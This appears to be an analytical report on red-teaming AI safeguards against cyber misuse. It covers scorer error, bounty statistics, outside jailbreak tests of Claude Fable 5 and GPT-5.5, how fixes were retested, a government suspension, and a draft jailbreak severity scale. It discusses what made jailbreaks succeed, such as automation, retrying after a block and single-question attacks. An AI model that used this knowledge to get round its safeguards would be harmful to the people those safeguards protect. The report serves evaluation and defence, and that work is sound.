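In the example, *q* is 2.98%, *f* is 2% and *s* is 100%, which gives the correct answer of 1%. But if the team had wrongly measured *f* as 2.5%, it would have calculated a rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. To measure *f* to within half a percentage point, the team would need about 3,000 harmless answers that people had checked. Microsoft's test set has about 200. A developer also can't use the correction to find out which of the 30 flags to fix.

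The MLCommons method avoids part of this problem by using the same scorer before and during the attacks, so a constant error affects both measurements and partly cancels out. However, an attack can change an answer's style as well as its content. If the scorer makes more errors on strange or rambling answers, those errors account for some of the measured loss of safety. MLCommons listed better scorer accuracy among its goals for version 1.0.

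### Human review, several judges and expert checks

When an automated scorer flags only a few answers, the simplest way to catch false flags is for people to read them all. Reading thirty answers takes an afternoon, and removing the false flags could make an alarming report accurate. Appeals like those in Gray Swan's competition can't replace this review because they mostly fix cases where an attempt was wrongly rejected.

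Reviewing only the flagged answers won't reveal bypasses that the scorer missed, so people also have to read some of the unflagged ones. Suppose the scorer caught only 7 of the 10 real bypasses. A reviewer who read 100 of the 973 unflagged answers at random would have only about a 28% chance of finding any of the three it missed. Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on the most harmful requests and on answers that the scorer scored as borderline.

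Another remedy is to use several judges. The PyRIT interview on Talk Python gives an example in which an answer counts as a success only if one scorer finds that the model did not refuse and another finds violent content. If two judges each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. But models tend to make similar mistakes. If half of each judge's false flags fell on the same answers, both would flag about 10 in 1,000. Requiring agreement also loses real bypasses, because either judge can reject one. A careful team would send disagreements to a person instead of discarding them.

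Saved logs make these checks easier. The UK AI Security Institute's tool can rescore a finished run with a different judge without querying the tested model again, and a reviewer can correct individual scores. An outside critic with the same log could also repeat the scoring. But the log may contain dangerous answers, so testers may have to share it only with people the developer trusts.

It takes an expert to reliably tell whether a dangerous answer is accurate, which neither a second judge nor a careful lay reader can do. Experts are too scarce to read thousands of answers, so it makes sense to have a model discard plain refusals, ordinary reviewers remove answers with obvious mistakes, and experts assess the rest. Testers can often check whether code works by running it in an isolated environment, without relying on anyone's opinion.

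The grading rules need as much care as the choice of judge. Scale AI, which sells red teaming to developers, companies and governments, gives each conversation two scores. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that graders score the user's request before they see the answer, because a more dangerous answer can make the same request look more malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

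The severity of a finding depends on both scores. If a model provides a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Scale's graders score each conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a working tool. They also record a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request.

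Separate scores make disagreements between graders easier to resolve, because the graders can see whether they disagree about the user's purpose or about the usefulness of the answer. The method is worth copying even though Scale has a commercial reason to promote it.

Scale's published results are less persuasive than its method. In September 2026 it sent 1,849 requests to six models and had a model judge the answers. The worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful help on 44% of requests, and the two best stayed under 1%. That gap is far too large for ordinary scoring errors to explain. But 1% of 1,849 is about 18 answers, and a judge with a 1% error rate on harmless answers would flag about that many by mistake. Oathout and colleagues do not give the judge's error rate, so the results can't show which of the two best models is safer.

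### Whether to publish the tools

Anyone can download PyRIT, garak, Inspect and promptfoo, including people who want to misuse a model. The main argument for accepting that risk is that organisations without a large security budget should still be able to test their systems. NVIDIA says on the *garak* site that the project aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line", and Microsoft gave a similar reason when it released PyRIT. A university laboratory with $25,000 could not pay engineers to build an equivalent, and a small company with a chatbot on its website may have nobody who knows how to attack one.

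Publishing a tool also makes test results easier to check. If a developer claims its new model resists known jailbreaks, outsiders can run the same probes. They can also find faults in the tool, and might eventually discover that a previously private scorer has a high error rate.

The argument against publishing these tools is that they save attackers the same labour. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 left out the work of building the software, much of which a free tool provides. Attackers can also ignore a scanner's false flags once they have found one attack that works. The tools' documentation describes no criminal use, but criminals have no reason to report it, so this is weak reassurance.

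How much attackers gain from a published tool depends on what it contains. A general framework with old attacks helps them little against a product whose developer has already run the same tests and fixed the problems. If the developer hasn't, the tool helps both attackers and developers. The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that known techniques still worked on some leading models in July 2026. Publishing a tool probably matters less for open-weight models, since people can remove the refusal training without a scanner.

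A tool that included a new attack that works on current products would give it to people who could never have found it, possibly before the developer had a fix. MLCommons invites researchers to contribute new jailbreaks to its benchmark, and planned better rules for telling developers about weaknesses before the public learns of them. Toolmakers could publish the framework, the scorer and the older tests, but hold back new attacks until developers have had time to respond. Testers with less money would keep most of the benefit. They would be some months behind the best-funded teams, but could still catch the weaknesses that an ordinary attacker is most likely to exploit.

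## Reading the results: the tests of Claude Fable 5 before release

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it published the results of seven outside tests of the model's safeguards against hacking, plus one of its own. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within hours, while a public competition had produced only two narrow ones after about 100,000 attempts. These results, reported in Anthropic's system card, seem to conflict, but both are probably accurate because the testers attacked different systems, followed different rules and defined success differently.

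### Who attacked what

Most of the testers worked from tasks that Anthropic had written, such as exploiting a software flaw, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. The tasks ranged from a few steps to long interactions. To succeed, a tester had to get the model to complete the task.

The safeguards have two stages. A "probe" monitors the model's internal activations and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps determine whether to block it. Each probe is specific to one model, so a test on another model does not test exactly the same safeguards. Many of the testers attacked the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. In the public competition, for example, Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data. The table lists this combination as the "near-copy".

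| Tester | What they attacked | Time or volume | Access and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; still testing at release | Free choice of targets; manual and automated attacks, with cybersecurity experts | Jailbreak for single questions; partial success on agent tasks |
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Near-copy | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No API access; no way to go back after a block | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
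| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Vetted participants; otherwise the same limits | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the near-copy | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on another approach | Example tasks from Anthropic | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably the near-copy | About 20 hours | One ransomware task; established techniques | No jailbreak |
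| ALICE | Near-copy | Not given | Example tasks from Anthropic | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | Not given | Free choice of targets; 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single questions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Built on a helpful-only model; could go back after a block | Completed 5% of short tasks |

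Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part in either bounty, so 1,000 hours could mean a hundred people working for ten hours each or a thousand people working for one hour each.

### Attacking a near-copy

Four of the seven outside tests, including by far the largest, relied wholly or mostly on the near-copy. This was a reasonable compromise, because Anthropic could hardly give the general public an unreleased model. Anthropic believes the two sets of defences are similar but acknowledges they are not identical. An attack that gets past one probe might fail against the other, so the near-copy could be easier or harder to bypass than the real product.

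The weaker model causes another problem, because a tester who got past the near-copy's safeguards could still fail if Opus 4.8 wasn't good enough at the task. In Anthropic's own Firefox evaluation, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in only 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without its cyber safeguards. The problem is clearest in the work of Trajectory Labs, whose testers got the near-copy to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, arguably the most serious result from any of the private firms. If the same bypass worked on Fable 5, it would probably produce exploits far more often.

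Anthropic limited this problem by choosing tasks that models slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 could usually complete. But this means that most of the testing used tasks that did not need Fable 5's extra ability, which was the reason for its stronger safeguards.

### Thirty-six seconds per attempt

The public bounty's 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds per attempt. This is normal for a crowd; participants in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025 averaged about 44 seconds per chat. But 36 seconds is very little time to plan an attack on a long hacking task, so many of the attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones.

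The hours are also a rough estimate. Anthropic believes the attempts correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours", which suggests that it calculated the hours from the attempts. If so, the hours add no evidence of effort beyond the number of attempts. At three minutes per attempt, the same attempts would have taken 5,000 hours.

Both jailbreaks that participants found worked on simpler tasks that have legitimate as well as harmful uses, and had to be tailored to each question. Participants together spent an average of 500 hours per jailbreak found. A criminal can't use this average to predict how long an attack would take, because it combines the work of people who were close to succeeding with that of people who never had a chance.

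The rules also restricted what participants could do. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other tools and AI models, as long as the model under attack did the key intellectual work. But without API access they could not run large automated attacks, and after a block they had to start again. A paying customer with API access faces neither restriction but risks losing the account.

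### What 2,000 failures can rule out

The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. A simple calculation shows how much this could prove at best. Suppose every submission had the same chance of success, *p*, and none affected any other. The chance that all 2,000 would fail is then (1 − *p*)^2000. To find the highest plausible value of *p*, set this equal to 5%:

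(1 − *p*)^2000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015.

If the true success rate were above 0.15%, or about 1 in 670, a run of 2,000 failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.15%. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of failures.

A rate of 0.15% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which grows quickly:

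| Tries | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 0.15% | Time at 36 seconds per try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 1 hour |
| 500 | 53% | 5 hours |
| 2,000 | 95% | 20 hours |

Even if all the assumptions held, 2,000 failures could not rule out a more than 50% chance that an attacker would succeed in one afternoon. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and account bans might stop the attacker long before the 500th try, but each of these claims needs separate evidence.

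The assumptions do not hold, however, because people reuse ideas, so submissions are not independent. If somebody submits 40 versions of an idea that can't work, the 40 failures provide little more evidence than one would. If the 2,000 submissions contained only 200 different ideas, the upper limit would be about 1.5% per idea, ten times higher. Counting people instead of ideas weakens the result further. If 30 people took part and all failed, up to about 10% of similar people might still be able to succeed.

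The chance of success also rises as attackers work out why earlier attempts failed, and the calculation cannot account for this. Testers who do not expect to win may stop learning and submit anything, which increases the number of attempts without adding evidence. Anthropic seems to have seen this risk. It continued the private bounty as paid hourly work to keep participants engaged, because the task was so difficult.

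The 0.15% limit applies only to that group of people working under those rules. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on the same model, more than 30 times the limit. The two results don't contradict each other, because the automated attacker's tasks were short and each run could last for hundreds of turns. But the comparison shows that the limit is a poor guide to how often an attacker with different methods would succeed.

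### Why a small team did better than the crowd

The public bounty found no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts, which by the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the success rate per attempt. Even at that limit, a tester working at the participants' pace would need about 230 hours to have a 50% chance of finding one. The AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws.

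Much of the difference probably comes from what each group was trying to do. The institute's first jailbreak worked on single questions. Bounty participants had to make the model finish a whole task, so a similar jailbreak would have produced some harmful answers but won no prize, and the published total would not include it. Trajectory Labs similarly got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but its search for a universal jailbreak still counts as a failure.

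The institute had not fully met the crowd's standard either. After about two more days, its jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it through a complete long task. The institute's testers were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

Automation probably helped as well. The institute combined manual work with automated attacks, which bounty participants could not run on a large scale. Anthropic's automated attacker also did better than the participants in the private bounty, although the attacker's tasks were easier.

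It is harder to tell how much skill mattered. Cybersecurity experts also helped the institute's red team with this test. But Trajectory Labs employs professionals too, and its testers spent about five days looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Professional skill therefore did not guarantee success, at least on the near-copy.

The near-copy is unlikely to be the main explanation. Participants in the private bounty attacked the real Fable 5 and found even less than those in the public one, although they made only a fiftieth as many submissions. The institute attacked the launch version, so it did not have an easier target.

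These tests differed in too many ways for anyone to measure how much each factor contributed. A developer could learn more by changing one condition at a time. For example, it could pay some bounty participants for answers to single questions, or give a randomly chosen group API access. If the group with API access found many more jailbreaks, the developer would know that its main bounty had led it to underestimate attackers who use automation.

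### When zero means thirty known techniques

The unnamed partner's result is the most comparable to the institute's, because both testers attacked the launch version of the safeguards and tried single questions about hacking. Yet the partner got no harmful answers, with or without the 30 public jailbreaks it tried.

The likely reason is that the partner tried techniques that Anthropic could already have trained its classifiers to catch, while the institute developed its own attacks. Fable 5's safeguards also withstood the fixed attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but that result calls for the same caution.

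0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for AI weaknesses, got a different result with a larger private collection of jailbreaks. It reported after the release that 11 of them worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. It expected to find more, because Anthropic suspended access before it had finished testing. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that its catalogue works, and its count may include jailbreaks for subjects other than hacking. Its result is still consistent with the score of zero on 30 public techniques. Fable 5 resisted known techniques much better than earlier models did, but that score did not mean that every existing technique would fail.

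### The institute's warning about its own figures

In the findings that Anthropic published, the institute warns against directly comparing its few hours on Fable 5 with its tests of other models, such as the six hours or so it needed for GPT-5.5. It had only a short time for the test and had to adapt its methods substantially to long agent tasks, so its time and effort do not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

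The testers had limited time and spent some of it adapting their tools, which probably made the safeguards look stronger than a longer test would have. Readers can't correct for this because nobody has published how much of the time went into the tools.

The result is also hard to compare with Anthropic's prediction that its classifiers would hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". For single questions, they held for a few hours. For complete long tasks, they were still holding when the institute reported, after a little over two days of testing. So the prediction was wrong if it covered single questions, and the test was too short to check it for long tasks. Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by defining "hold up" before the test.

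### What Anthropic's summaries support

Most people will have read the launch announcement rather than the system card. That announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. It added that outside organisations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far", although the UK institute had made progress towards one.

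The announcement is accurate but leaves out a lot. One claim is limited to long agent tasks, which leaves out the institute's jailbreak for single questions. The phrase "no universal jailbreaks" leaves out the bounty's two narrow ones and the Firefox exploit. The system card gives a rough estimate of 1,000 hours, but the announcement says "over 1,000 hours" and doesn't mention that this work was on the near-copy.

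The definition of a universal jailbreak also changed. In the system card, it is a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. A footnote to the announcement describes it as one that lets somebody use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". A technique that worked on most tasks, but only half of the time, might be universal under the first definition but not the second.

According to SC Media, Anthropic said that the tasks for its automated attacker were mostly simple, and that on more complex and realistic ones the company had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system". That wording excludes the Firefox exploit, because Trajectory Labs obtained it on the near-copy. But the institute's partial success on agent tasks involved Fable 5's launch safeguards, so the statement is true only if partial success does not count as a successful jailbreak.

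Anthropic's claim had become broader by 12 June, when it suspended access to the model. According to a summary of its statement that day by Penligent, a security vendor, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours on red teaming, and none had found a universal jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber capabilities. The hours of outside testing in the system card add up to only about 1,100, even if Trajectory Labs' ten days are counted as full working days. This leaves out the institute, ALICE and the private bounty, for which the card gives no totals. Most of the "thousands" must therefore come from work for which the card reports no hours.

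When Fable 5 came out, none of the outside testers had reported a technique that reliably got it through most long hacking tasks. This finding is valuable, but it does not show that the model would refuse single questions from a skilled attacker, or that a universal jailbreak was far away. Anthropic concluded in the card that jailbreaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult, though not impossible". That conclusion fits the results for long tasks much better than those for single questions.

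Simula, a Norwegian research centre, found a similar pattern elsewhere in the card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had reported several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and that outsiders could not reproduce some of the strongest benchmark results. Simula saw similar problems in system cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did in some respects. The safeguard tests also support that last judgement. Anthropic printed the institute's findings and warning at length and listed the bounty's main limitations itself, which made it possible to check its summary.

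### How the later system cards differ

The June results were soon out of date. After the Amazon report, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In September the company released Fable 5.1 and changed its account of outside testing in several ways.

The biggest improvement is that the contracted testers attacked Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic also gives more figures. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, while 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts. Neither got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Trajectory Labs averaged about 41 seconds per request, close to the public crowd's pace in June, so speed alone doesn't separate experts from amateurs. The comparison is rough because an attempt in the bounty could contain several requests.

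Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5 with its own tasks and an automated attacker. The attacker got useful information for two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and for none of 100 plainly harmful ones. By the rule of three, its true success rate on plainly harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%.

The September card's account of robustness testing for Fable 5.1 gives more precise figures than those from June, but it includes no bounty totals and no result from the UK institute. The institute had supplied the least reassuring evidence in June, and its testers had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

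Anthropic also decided which of the contractors' findings counted. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic concluded after review that all 11 consisted of help that its policy allows. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5's help. That may well be true, and the company could have tested it by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone.

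Policy changes make the counts harder to compare. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. An answer that testers might have reported as a bypass in June could therefore be permitted behaviour in September. Anthropic had also changed the tasks for its automated attacker, so it retested the older models before comparing them. On the new version of the test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

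Anthropic's main claim also changed between June and September. In June, it emphasised that testers had found no universal jailbreak. In September, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and said the same was still true of Fable 5. Its draft severity scale combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique that took specialists months to find, and that they kept confidential, scores zero on the last. A universal jailbreak known only to a government team might therefore fall short of critical. The September wording better describes the immediate danger to the public, but it does not mean that testers found no universal jailbreak.

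Anthropic released the next version on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). That version's system card also mentions the UK institute, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the institute's testing under alignment, which concerns the model's own conduct. The institute may have tested the safeguards as well, but this listing doesn't establish that.

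### A checklist for any published test

- **Target:** Which model and which version of the safeguards did each tester attack? If it was a stand-in, was it capable enough to do the tasks?
- **Effort:** How many people took part, and for how long? Divide the hours by the attempts to see how much thought each one could have received.
- **Zero successes:** Divide three by the number of attempts to get the upper limit on the success rate, then work out how soon a persistent attacker could succeed at that rate. If the attempts repeated the same ideas, the real limit is higher.
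- **Definition of success:** Did testers need one answer, one finished task or a technique that worked on most tasks? Look for partial results that fell just below the bar.
- **Conditions:** Could testers automate their attacks and retry after a block? Were they exempt from account bans?
- **Techniques:** Did testers invent new attacks, or only try ones that the developer could already have seen?
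- **Judging:** Who decided whether a disputed result counted, and did the policy change after the previous test?
- **Wording:** Compare the summary with the testers' own words. Check what phrases such as "universal", "so far" and "production system" exclude.
- **Date:** Had the testers finished when the developer published, and has it changed the safeguards since?

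## Reporting, fixing and retesting

Finding a jailbreak makes a product safer only if the developer fixes the weakness. Someone has to report it to a person who can act on it. The developer then reproduces the attack, decides how urgent it is (triage), changes the safeguards, checks that the change worked and informs the public. Each of these steps has gone wrong at least once since late 2025, sometimes at companies that took the report seriously.

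### An unchecked fix for GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

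The updates may have stopped the jailbreak entirely, or they may have stopped only the exact attack in the report and left close variants that an expert could find in an afternoon. They may also have been sound but misconfigured in the product that customers use. This is plausible because a configuration error had already spoiled the version meant for the institute.

To tell these cases apart, the original testers would need to replay their attack, spend a few hours modifying it, and repeat both steps on the live product. Without such a retest, the public knows only that a universal jailbreak existed and that OpenAI responded to it.

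Results for the next model, GPT-5.6, give some idea of what a retest of GPT-5.5 might have found. The institute did retest GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's fixes, and it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before launch. This does not prove that GPT-5.5's final safeguards were weak, but it is a good reason not to assume that a fix works without testing it.

Later in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". These were separate campaigns by other outside red teams, so the claim does not cover the institute's jailbreak, though a reader could easily assume it does. OpenAI does not name those teams, give their hours or say who verified the jailbreaks.

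OpenAI deserves credit for choosing to disclose the failed check. A commissioner can make a repeat less likely by reserving some of the testers' time for after the fix and agreeing beforehand whether a failed retest delays the launch.

### Old jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra

Software companies use regression testing to check that old bugs haven't returned in a new version. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red teaming, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model.

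Old jailbreaks can work again on a new model because each model is trained afresh and may respond differently to an attack that its predecessor had learned to refuse. A jailbreak could also do more harm with Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

However, a regression test covers only a fixed set of known attacks. If Astra blocked all of 200 old jailbreaks, that would show that the 200 fixes still worked, but it would be little evidence that Astra could block a modified version of one. OpenAI's automated attackers partly fill this gap, but OpenAI builds and runs those too.

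OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This complicates retesting, because a red team working from a flagged account would face a stricter model than a new customer does. The team's report needs to state which setting it tested.

The overview mentions "external jailbreak testing" but names no outside testers. The system card adds the four private organisations and SecureBio's test of biology requests, but doesn't say how many people the four organisations assigned or how many hours they worked. Readers therefore cannot tell how hard any outsider tried to break the repaired safeguards.

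### Amazon's report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the White House issued its executive order on AI security. Officials had told Anthropic beforehand that they would treat Fable 5 as the order's first test, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

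Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked for feedback. An Amazon spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks, and that "we don't share the details of these discussions".

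Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call officials gave no details of the weakness and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. Fox Business named neither person, so outsiders have little basis for judging whose account is right. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic had no realistic chance to reproduce, grade and fix the weakness in time.

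The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

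Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if that standard were applied to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

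The government's side described something much worse. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The report gave no technical evidence for this, and Anthropic's account contradicts it. But Anthropic's own account changed on 30 June, when the company added that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. A developer's first description of a finding can be incomplete even if it is sincere, so it should be treated as provisional.

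More than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions on Anthropic, the Miami Herald reported. Export-control specialists questioned the legal basis, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

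*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focused more on the lack of a procedure for handling such reports. It noted that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute two weeks later. The administration had attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called the finding narrow. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process in which they would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, grade it and decide what to make public. This would have provided an independent answer to the main factual question of whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything that weaker models would not.

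The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them.

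### What the new classifier fixed and what it cost

The most visible change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Several important claims about the repair rest on Anthropic's word. It reported the 99% figure without saying how many attempts the figure is based on. It ran the comparison that found weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

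*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, overstates this last claim by saying that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post does not report this. CAISI may have checked the number, but praise for the safeguards in general does not show that it measured this particular fix.

Even with a 99% block rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The fix therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's second claim, that whatever gets through is too vague to be useful. A retest by Amazon's researchers could have checked this claim and shown whether the classifier also stops variants of the technique. Anthropic worked closely with Amazon on reviewing the report but does not mention such a retest.

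Anthropic warned that, with the repair in place, the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Anthropic did not say how much more often this would happen. Even a small increase could affect many people. For example, if users sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged one more in every 1,000, it would interrupt 10,000 more requests a day. These numbers are hypothetical, but a developer has the real ones and could publish them with the block rate.

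Outsiders have measured some of the drawbacks of Fable 5's other safeguards. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused medical test questions far more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. It largely declined to attempt two of the benchmarks, one on rare diseases and one on pathology images. When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as its predecessors on every benchmark. The study did not test the new hacking classifier, but it shows how a safeguard can make a capable model look incapable. A classifier also switched a Resilient Cyber writer from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 while he was looking for research on jailbreaks.

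These switches between models can also spoil an outside retest. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback. A red team that missed a switch could report a bypass of Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 had written the answer.

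### A scale for severity

Much of the June dispute was about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the two sides had no common scale for judging it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

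An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If experts must sort a few good answers from many bad ones, the score falls, because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
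- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns expertise in getting AI models to cooperate. A jailbreak could help a professional hacker a great deal but require a specialist in language models to operate it.

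Assessors may raise the provisional level if it seems to understate the danger, for instance because the developer cannot fix the weakness soon or because the weakness combines with another open finding. They may not lower it, so a company that scores a jailbreak as high cannot reduce it to medium by citing special circumstances.

The published examples span the scale. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a CJS-4 example, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A demonstration of a basic database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

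Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic considers hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw at different times.

The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021. Suppose the jailbreak scored 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it worked on only one flaw, and 2 in total on the remaining axes, with all scores invented to show the method. The sum is 6. Assessors could then raise the resulting level, because Anthropic lists a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

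If the same jailbreak made the same model produce the same answer today, the capability gain would be 0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. Under the rules, scoring stops when the capability gain is 0, so the other 2 points would no longer count and the finding would become CJS-0.

This is sensible if the aim is to measure how much a jailbreak adds to the world's danger. But a grade needs a date, because the floor restrains assessors only within a single assessment and a later one can give a lower grade. A serious finding could also become minor without the developer fixing anything, as rival models and public tools caught up. The grade also depends on choosing the right comparison. A weaker model that finds the same flaw only when told where to look has not matched the jailbroken model.

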